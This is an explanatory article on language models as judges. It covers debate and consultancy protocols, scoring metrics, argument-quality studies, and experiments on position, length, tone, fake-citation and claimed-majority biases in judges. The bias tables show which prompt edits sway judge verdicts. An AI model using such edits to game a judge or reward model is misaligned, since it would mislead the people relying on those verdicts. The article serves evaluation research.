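# Language models as judges of argument, and whether debate makes their verdicts more reliable

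## What is a language-model judge, and how does debate change its task?

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads text, usually written by another language model, and returns a verdict in the form of a score, a choice between two answers, or a ruling that an answer is right or wrong. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots, grade answers that no simple program could mark, and supply rewards in training. Most judges read the question and the answer once before deciding. In debate, a format that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models first argue against each other, and the judge decides after reading the transcript. Debate changes the judge's task from finding the fault in a wrong answer to checking a fault that another model claims to have found.

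### What goes in and what comes out

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They did not claim to have invented it, and cited an earlier blog post of their own and work by other groups. They wanted to use it because human ratings are slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, do badly on open-ended questions.

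Zheng and colleagues described three formats. In single-answer grading, the prompt contains a question and one answer, and the judge writes a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt for comparison. The instructions list criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and specify the format of the last line so that a program can extract the verdict.

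Comparing every pair of models takes 15 match-ups for six models and 1,770 for sixty. Scoring each answer separately avoids that growth, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A reference answer helps most on factual questions where the judge may not know the answer, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It also suits detailed marking. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges score one student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, taking missing steps and partial credit into account.

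Benchmarks were the first big use. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and in June 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) printed GPT-4's MT-Bench grades beside ratings from 42,000 human votes. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. (Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, and Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, both list Chatbot Arena among the benchmarks that rely on model judges. Its ratings come from people.)

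Judges are also used in training, where their mistakes have longer-lasting consequences. In the simplest arrangement, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge's score is the reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while the second only withholds a reward.

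### One wrong answer under each procedure

The running example comes from Zheng and colleagues. Benjamin buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45, for a total of 280 dollars. Asked for the total, one chatbot answered 115 and another 295. GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly calculated the subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second chatbot right. When given the problem without the chatbots' answers, GPT-4 got 280.

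So the judge could do the sum, but the answer it was shown misled it. The same thing happened in 2023 when GPT-4 judged ten maths questions twice each, with the answers in both orders. It approved a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given its own independently written solution as a reference. Bookshop arithmetic is no longer much of a test, but an answer that lists 100, 90 and 90 and then concludes "295" can stand in for any solution with a hidden error.

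In *single-shot judging*, the judge reads the problem and the answer once and gives a verdict, without arguments from any other model. Experimenters often also run *direct question answering*, in which the judge model solves the problem without being given an answer. This measures how hard the task is for the judge more than how well it assesses other models' work.

In *consultancy*, one model argues for 295 and nobody opposes it. The consultant might walk through the three subtotals, all of them correct, and pass quickly over the addition. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to separate the effect of opposition from the effect of giving the judge more reasoning to read, since consultancy provides only the extra reasoning. In some experiments the researcher assigns the answer, so the consultant sometimes has to defend a claim it would not have made. In open consultancy, the model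 defends its own answer. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because, they argue, forced advocacy can make consultancy artificially weak, which would make debate look better than it is.

In an *assigned-sides debate*, the experimenter tells one debater to defend 280 and the other to defend 295. The first can point to the addition, while the second has to dispute it or draw attention away from it. The judge then picks a side. This design helps the judge considerably even before the debate starts, because it usually guarantees that one of the two answers is right, so a random guess would be correct half the time.

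*Proposer-critic debate* has no such guarantee. One model gives an answer, a second assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer. After the critic's opening assessment, both models make two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously within each round. The researchers also ran an openings-only version, in which the judge reads only the answer and the critic's first assessment. Without the critic, that version is single-shot judging.

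In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic agree with the proposer. A reader of the team's online account thought this was not debate and called the set-up "a scaffolded grader". The team accepted that their format is not adversarial and said they also want to test zero-sum debate. A critic who is free to agree can make the same mistake as the proposer. In one pilot run, on an olympiad problem about sharing out sweets among 25 students, the proposer gave the wrong answer, 300, and the critic called the derivation "logically sound".

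In the bookshop case, the judge can see everything the debaters see. Other experiments use a *hidden-text setting*, in which the debaters can read a source text but the judge cannot. The arguments then also give the judge information it could not otherwise get, and a gain from debate may come more from this information than from better checking.

Much of the literature calls *deliberation among judges* debate, but the participants have a different job. Several judges look at the answer 295, exchange views, and agree on a verdict. In CourtEval, one of the systems that Yu reviews, a grader scores the answer, a critic attacks the score, a defender argues for the answer, and the grader revises the score. In *SLMJury* (2026), three judges reach separate verdicts, then criticise and refine them for up to five rounds. *SLMJury* also tests the simpler *panel vote*, in which judges decide independently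 and the majority verdict stands. Voting helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how much their mistakes differ instead of assuming that they do.

### What "reliable" can mean

A judge might be considered reliable if its verdicts match a known answer. The judge should reject 295 because the total is 280. *SLMJury* measures reliability this way, comparing 64,824 verdicts per judge configuration with those of a program that has the answer key. This is the cleanest test available, but it needs a key, and a key to the final answer does not cover the reasoning. Elasky and colleagues describe a maths run in which the proposer reached the right number through a step it never justified, and the critic accepted the step. Approval was still the correct verdict according to the key, because the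 final number was right.

When there is no answer key, researchers instead measure how often the judge agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues collected votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, and found that GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those often-quoted figures exclude ties. Including ties, and counting as ties the GPT-4 verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other. But agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. If hurried raters wrongly accept 295, a judge that makes the same mistake still scores well.

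The remaining sense is stability, meaning that the verdict stays the same when the judge is run again or when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers or the formatting. One measure is *swap consistency*, the share of pairs on which a judge names the same winner in both orders. Measurement theorists reserve the word "reliable" for this kind of stability and call an instrument "valid" if it measures the right thing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) follow that usage in the title *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring answers in one position.

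Stability is the easiest of these properties to achieve and the least informative alone, since a judge that always returns the same verdict is perfectly stable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measured both how often a verdict holds under an edit that should not matter and how often it changes under an edit that should. The judges had to spot scientific claims that go beyond the evidence. At a setting where seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. Agreement among judges can be similarly uninformative. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, yet they were a poor guide to what the humans thought.

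### Scoring the judge

Suppose a judge approves all 1,000 answers it is given, of which 608 are correct. These figures follow an illustration by Elasky and colleagues.

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the key. Here it is 0.608, which can seem passable even though the judge has caught no errors.

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for two classes, correct answers and incorrect answers. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, recall is the share of the class that the judge identifies, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The always-approving judge has precision 0.608 and recall 1 on correct answers, so its F1 is 0.756. It identifies none of the incorrect answers, so its F1 on them is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.378.

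*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that approves every answer would match the key on 60.8% of them, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

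The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and key. Write TP for correct answers approved, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers approved and FN for correct answers rejected. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1. For the always-approving judge, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Two more invented judges, evaluating the same 1,000 answers, show how the measures can differ.

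| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.608 | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each answer (expected result) | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 412 of the 608 correct answers and 196 of the 392 wrong ones | 0.608 | 0.589 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the judge that approves everything from the one that catches half the errors. Macro-F1 does, but it also ranks the judge that tosses a coin well above the one that approves everything, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. The reader who questioned the critic's role also raised this problem: if consultancy makes judges agree more, macro-F1 could favour debate only because its verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues conceded the point about the metric and recalculated with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers approved plus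 the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. J is 0 for any judge that guesses, whatever its approval rate. Reporting several measures together is sensible, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, gives accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa.

Kappa also needs careful interpretation. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a raw agreement of 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of only 0.511. Chance can explain only part of that gap, though they attribute the gap to it. With two equally common labels, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and their kappa appears to include.

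### More reliable than what?

Whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. On maths problems with one pair of models, gpt-oss-120B arguing and gpt-oss-20B judging, Elasky and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.746 for debate and 0.682 for consultancy. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it read only the answer, with no arguments. Debate did better than consultancy here only because consultancy lowered the judge's score.

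Tasks also differ in how far the judge can check an answer. A sum has an answer key and the judge can redo it, a question about a hidden text leaves the judge dependent on what the debaters quote, and an essay has no key. Debate costs more than single-shot judging, which takes one model call once the answer exists. An openings-only debate takes two calls, the full format of Elasky and colleagues takes six, and the deliberation in *SLMJury* can take eighteen. The same money could instead improve judging without debate. When Soumik gave a cheap judge and a leading model a detailed rubric and showed them each pair in both orders, the cheap judge agreed slightly better with people, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison rather than 1.5 cents. The question is therefore whether debate yields more correct verdicts, closer agreement with people or steadier judgements than the best method without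 debate at the same cost, and on which kinds of task.

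## Can language models tell a good argument from a bad one?

Current language models usually pick the same argument as people when people clearly prefer one, but do little better than chance when people are almost evenly split. A debate judge needs to be able to tell good arguments from bad ones because it has to decide from the arguments it reads. This skill is not enough, though, because the side that argues better can still be wrong.

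### What makes an argument good

The standard account comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, who surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combined them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. Overall quality is one of them, and three others sit just below it:

- *Cogency* is logical quality. A cogent argument has acceptable premises that bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to draw it.
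- *Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, or success in persuading the audience. It depends on the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and the order of the points.
- *Reasonableness* is dialectical quality. Reasonable argumentation helps to settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one could expect.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars. A resident tells the council that a car nearly hit a neighbour's child there last spring, and asks how many near misses it will take. The speech is clear and moving, so it may well be effective, but one near miss is weak evidence. An engineer then presents ten years of accident counts from similar streets, in a table full of unexplained abbreviations. The argument is cogent, but the abbreviations mean it will persuade almost nobody. Neither speaker addresses the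 obvious objection that the traffic would move to the next street, so both arguments do badly on reasonableness.

The taxonomy also covers fallacies, which are errors in reasoning such as an irrelevant premise or an unjustified appeal to emotion. Each fallacy violates at least one of the dimensions of a good argument.

Wachsmuth and colleagues left truth out of the 15 dimensions because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. They ask only that premises be acceptable, meaning rational to believe. Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion must follow from them. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, show why soundness is a poor standard for everyday argument. "All cats are mammals, therefore, all cats are mammals" is sound but gives nobody a new reason to believe anything. An "organic" sticker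 on an orange is a good reason to think the orange was grown organically, even though someone could have put the sticker on the wrong orange.

Ivanova and Gubelmann also argue that whether a premise is acceptable, relevant or sufficient depends on the audience, so rating an argument's dialectical quality without its context makes little sense. Many of the experiments with language models collect such ratings anyway.

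### The first tests

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, gave undergraduates and two models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, the 320 short arguments that three experts had rated for the 2017 taxonomy. All raters scored every dimension as low, medium or high. The researchers ran each prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate rater. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle more than two raters.

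The experts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.40, and the students at 0.37. Repeated runs of GPT-3.5 agreed at 0.73 to 0.78, and those of PaLM 2 at up to 0.99, but these high figures show only that each model gave similar answers from run to run.

To compare models with people, the researchers kept only the arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, gave the same score. The experts were unanimous on between 53 and 136 arguments, depending on the dimension. On the arguments the researchers kept, PaLM 2's agreement with people was highest, at 0.71, for appropriate tone and for relevance to the issue. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about whether an argument gave enough support for its conclusion. The selection probably overstates both models' agreement with people, because it removes every argument on which the human raters disagreed.

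Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend models as additional raters, because adding PaLM 2's ratings to the experts' raised the group's agreement. Adding five PaLM 2 ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, but adding only one lowered it to 0.37. Five near-identical sets of ratings will raise the average agreement of almost any group, whatever their quality.

Both models are long out of date. The study's lasting contribution is its comparison with human raters, who agreed little with one another.

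### Rating debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, using speeches that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate against people. The benchmark has 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 topics. Human expert debaters gave 152 of them, and older automatic systems generated the others or assembled them from existing text. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models the same task.

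They measured agreement in two ways. First, they took pairs of human raters who had at least 50 speeches in common, replaced one rater with a model, and calculated a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Second, they used Kendall's tau to compare the model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. A judge's general harshness or leniency does not affect tau.

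On kappa, several models did as well as a typical human rater, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly on both kappa and tau. Above that size, larger models generally did better, with some odd exceptions. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen beat GPT-4o on kappa, and o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, fell behind on tau.

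Part of the explanation is that kappa favours judges whose scores are distributed like people's, and the stronger models were stricter than people. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as the human raters did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A strict judge can rank the speeches correctly and still do poorly on kappa. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version on kappa but lower on tau, the ranking measure. The kappa figures are also noisy, because any two human raters scored few of the same speeches. None of this explains o3's poor result on tau, and Sternlicht and colleagues don't explain it either.

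GPT-4.1 then wrote 152 new speeches, and five of the best judges all rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is hard to tell whether they were better. The judges may have been rewarding tidiness, since the human speeches were transcripts of live delivery, including false starts, while GPT-4.1's had neat paragraphs with an introduction and a summary.

### Choosing the better argument

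A debate judge has to compare two sides, which is a different task from scoring arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models, a small one they call 4B and a larger one with 31 billion parameters, on 15,000 pairs of short arguments about the same topic. Crowd ratings between 0 and 1 determined which argument in each pair counted as better. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and calculated accuracy only on pairs where it chose the same argument both times.

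| Gap between the two crowd ratings | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.25 | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| More than 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |

The larger model was only slightly more accurate than the small one. Its main advantage was that it failed to settle on an argument less often, in 10.7% of pairs compared with 33.5%. The top row matters most for debate, because two equally capable debaters will often produce arguments of similar quality, and these judges do worst on such pairs.

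Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) report weaker results in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They asked 12 open-weight models to compare arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, and checked the answers against 13,952 human comparisons. The best set-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three worked examples in the prompt, matched the human rater's answer (first argument, second argument or tie) 52.9% of the time. Always answering "first" would have matched about 47% of the time.

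Ocampo and colleagues describe the Llama model's kappa of 0.493 as moderate agreement, but the figure looks too high. Their random guesser gets a kappa of 0.286, when it should get roughly 0. Given how often the human raters chose each label, chance agreement should be around 40%, which would put the model's kappa near 0.2. Noise in the human labels may partly explain the low agreement, since only one crowdworker judged each pair. When the researchers combined all the comparisons into a ranking of 1,271 arguments, which averages out some of that noise, the model's ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human one.

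Studies of complete debates are rarer, and their judges' verdicts are harder to check. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models judged 60 debates between different models. The side opposing the motion won 71.7%, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. Without verdicts from human experts, they could not tell whether the jury was biased or the opposition had argued better, so they based their main conclusions on other evidence.

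*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a similar problem with leading models as judges of automated debaters. The judges scored replies on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. They often agreed strongly with one another, partly because models from the same family tend to judge alike, but accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was widest on the maxim closest to truth, the maxim of quality, which tells speakers to say only what they believe and have evidence for.

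### People disagree too

All of these studies except the last treat human opinion as the standard, or would have liked to, but people often disagree about how good an argument is. When seven of the researchers behind the 2017 taxonomy first tested it on 20 comments, their agreement (alpha) was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They rewrote the guidelines and chose three raters for the full set, but those three gave identical overall quality scores to only 44% of the arguments.

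Legal experts do not seem to find it any easier. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when choosing at random would have produced agreement on about 90. Both experts, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither expert did.

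So a model that often disagrees with a human rater may be no worse than a second human rater. Averaging many people's ratings, as the speech benchmark does, cancels out individual quirks but leaves any bias the raters share. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) found one such bias among people who listened to full debates between AI systems. When both sides debated reasonably well, the listeners relied more on what they already believed about the motion than on how the debaters had argued. A model that perfectly predicted such an audience's verdicts would reproduce its opinions about the motion as well as its judgments of the arguments.

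### Arguing better and being right

Even if human raters agreed perfectly and a model matched them every time, a debate judge would still face a deeper problem, because debate uses who argued better as evidence about who is right, and those are different questions.

In the orange example, a judge can rate the arguments correctly and still reach a false verdict. Two debaters disagree about whether an orange was grown organically. The first points to the sticker, the shop's good record and the inspections that growers must pass before they can use the label. The second replies that the orange looks too shiny. The first debater has plainly argued better on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, so the judge rules for the first debater. But a packer put the stickers on the wrong crate, so the verdict is false, and a better judge of arguments would make the same mistake with more confidence.

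In the bookshop example, the judge could avoid this trap by redoing the sum. Nobody can check the orange example that way, and many of the questions people want debated are more like the orange example.

Some evidence suggests the gap is wide in practice. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, law students rated GPT-5.4's reasoning about 22 free-speech cases, and the researchers checked whether the model had predicted the court's ruling. The reasoning scored 4.27 out of 5 for comprehensiveness when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation between quality and correctness was 0.08. A prompt written by a legal expert produced the best-rated reasoning, but the predictions made with it were no more accurate than answering "violation" every time. The study gives no reason to assume a strong connection between quality and correctness, though with so few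 cases and most ratings near the top of the scale, it could easily have missed a real one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models can win more debates on one side of a question while writing better-rated arguments for the other. They recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate them before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Debaters won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the debate verdicts or the ratings are closer to the truth.

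De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped that training a model to argue better would also make it judge better. They trained the small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself preferred when acting as judge. The model became more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. The researchers tested only one small model and trained each version only once, though two variants of the method also left it worse at the fables than before training.

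### Does an opponent close the gap?

Supporters of debate reasonably reply that these examples mostly leave out a competent opponent. If the second debater knows about the packer's mistake and mentions it, the argument from the sticker fails. The first debater cannot answer this objection, so its case is no longer the better one, and the judge reaches the right verdict by judging the same way as before. A false claim usually has a flaw that an opponent can find. On this view, ratings of isolated speeches understate how well a judge can decide after hearing both sides.

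I think the reply is right, but it depends on the opponent finding the flaw and explaining it clearly, and on the judge giving it enough weight. If neither debater knows about the packer, the debate changes nothing.

The rules of debating can also widen the gap. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the researchers told the debaters that any unanswered argument would count as conceded. That rule makes sense in a contest of debating skill, but it is a poor guide to what is true, because a debater who makes five false claims and has four of them refuted still gets credit for the fifth.

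The honest side can have an advantage even without an opponent. Carro and colleagues found that models were also more persuasive when defending their own view in consultancy, with no opponent to expose a weak case.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 that have an accepted answer. Even after reading debates in which an opponent could object, ordinary model judges got about three claims in ten wrong. GPT-4o judged 69.8% correctly and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Models told to judge as a particular kind of person did better than the human judges.

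## How far do order and length sway a single-shot verdict?

On standard test pairs, the leading judge models of 2026 rarely change their verdict when two answers swap places, and padding an answer now tends to hurt its chances. Smaller judges are much easier to sway, and order alone decided almost half of one small model's verdicts. All judges are less consistent when the answers are similar in quality. Researchers have studied formatting and tone less, but these can affect verdicts more than order or length.

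### Isolating a bias

A judge has *position bias* if it prefers an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and *verbosity bias* if it prefers a longer answer whose extra length adds nothing. A single verdict cannot reveal either bias, since a judge that picks the first, longer answer may have picked the better one.

Researchers therefore change one feature and keep everything else the same. To test for position bias, they show the judge the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, or put the same text in both places so that only position could explain a preference. To test for verbosity bias, they pad one answer with words that add no content. A padded solution to the bookshop problem might read, "The novels, of which there are five, cost 20 dollars each, so that the five novels taken together come to 100 dollars."

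Soumik built pairs like these, on which an unbiased judge should declare a tie, and gave each judge a signed bias score:

b = share of verdicts for the target answer − share of verdicts for the other answer

For position, the target is the answer shown first. For verbosity, it is the longer answer, and for style, the answer formatted in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Ties count for neither side. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 8, and declares 12 ties, its score is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44.

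Swapping real answers needs more care, because judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those changes. They call the result the *excess*:

E = share of verdicts that change after an edit − share that change on plain repetition

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the prompt is merely repeated, and an edit would by itself change 20 of 100. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 verdicts, so the researcher sees 26 changes. The excess over repetition is 26 − 10 = 16 per 100, a little below the true 20. In general, if the edit would change a share q of verdicts, chance changes a share r, and the two act independently, then the excess is E = q(1 − 2r). The excess can understate a bias but cannot overstate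 it, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often on edited and repeated prompts. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased in a test only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5 per 100.

### Judges of 2024 and judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues took most of their material from CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases. One part has 439 questions, on topics from code to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The other has maths and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result, one deliberately less clear and coherent. In every prompt, they instructed the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. They left out three of CALM's biases, including self-preference.

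GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent the judges of 2024. Five newer models represent those of 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The study also covers eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose.

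The table gives the excess over chance per 100 verdicts. In the last row the verdict should change, so the figures there give the excess of verdicts that wrongly stayed the same.

| Edit to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
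| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak model's on the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
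| Remark about one assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Note that one assistant is, for example, a refugee | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Note that one assistant is a software engineer | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Better answer's reasoning turned into nonsense | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the newer language models, and their response to length has reversed. Padding the worse answer cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better one raised it to 95%, so it was rewarding length. The 2026 judges penalize padding. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded, but barely changed when the worse one was. CALM padded only the worse answer, and a judge that penalizes length looks perfectly robust on that test.

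The newer judges are no harder to sway overall. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median 2026 judge changes 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. But different features sway them, and tone now has one of the largest effects. In one example, a clear solution to a sum about car prices becomes "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" followed by the same arithmetic. When the better answer had an angry, sad, fearful or cheerful tone, the 2026 judges' median accuracy dropped from 97% to 30%. Accuracy did not drop when the worse answer had one of these tones.

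These figures need a cautious reading because both answers to those questions are correct. A judge that switches is choosing a calm but muddled solution over a clear but angry one, and the rewriting may also have made the better answer less clear. The citation results are also open to doubt, because GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations, including a quotation attributed to Nelson Mandela about a young bird leaving its nest. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. Marking an answer down for a made-up citation could be sound judgement, so the largest effects in the table are also the least clearly errors. Lukassen and colleagues accept that only a test with real citations could settle the matter.

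A claimed majority is a cleaner case, since a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" is no evidence of an answer's quality. The 2026 language models mostly ignore such claims, but five of the eight decision models do not. A claimed majority of 90% sways all eight more than one of 60%. Retraining can apparently create this weakness, since Qwen3.8-27B changes 6 verdicts per 100 in response to the claim, while two decision models built on it change 26 and 27. The study cannot establish whether the cause is the retraining itself, the form of the request or the missing explanation.

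The nonsense test is easy. One rewritten solution calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo still missed many such rewrites, while the 2026 judges missed few. But their success here is little evidence that they would catch the mistake in the bookshop answer, where every line looks ordinary.

At the median, however, a 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as a decision model and takes six times as long. But the same prompts tend to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge, with a correlation of 0.95, so replacing a language-model judge with a decision model, or using one to check the other, would leave many of the same weaknesses in place.

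### Length and formatting

Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and found that length did not affect them all in the same way. Each test pair consisted of a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version of 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts.

| Judge | Verbosity score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
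| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers. But with only 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence of any preference unless it judged nearly all the pairs to be ties. The high scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be due to chance.

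To test whether the judges could recognise useful length, Soumik also cut full answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these 25 pairs. Llama and Gemini can therefore tell when an answer is incomplete, but they still favour answers that have only been padded.

These results may differ from those for the 2026 judges partly because the padding was different. Soumik's expansions elaborate on the answer, which a reader might find helpful. CALM's prompt specified "semantically redundant" phrases, which are harder to justify as helpful.

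Length and content vary together in ordinary answers, so researchers need people's choices for comparison. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer no more often than people did when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. That is a modest bias, and some of it may reflect content that the judges weighted more heavily than people did.

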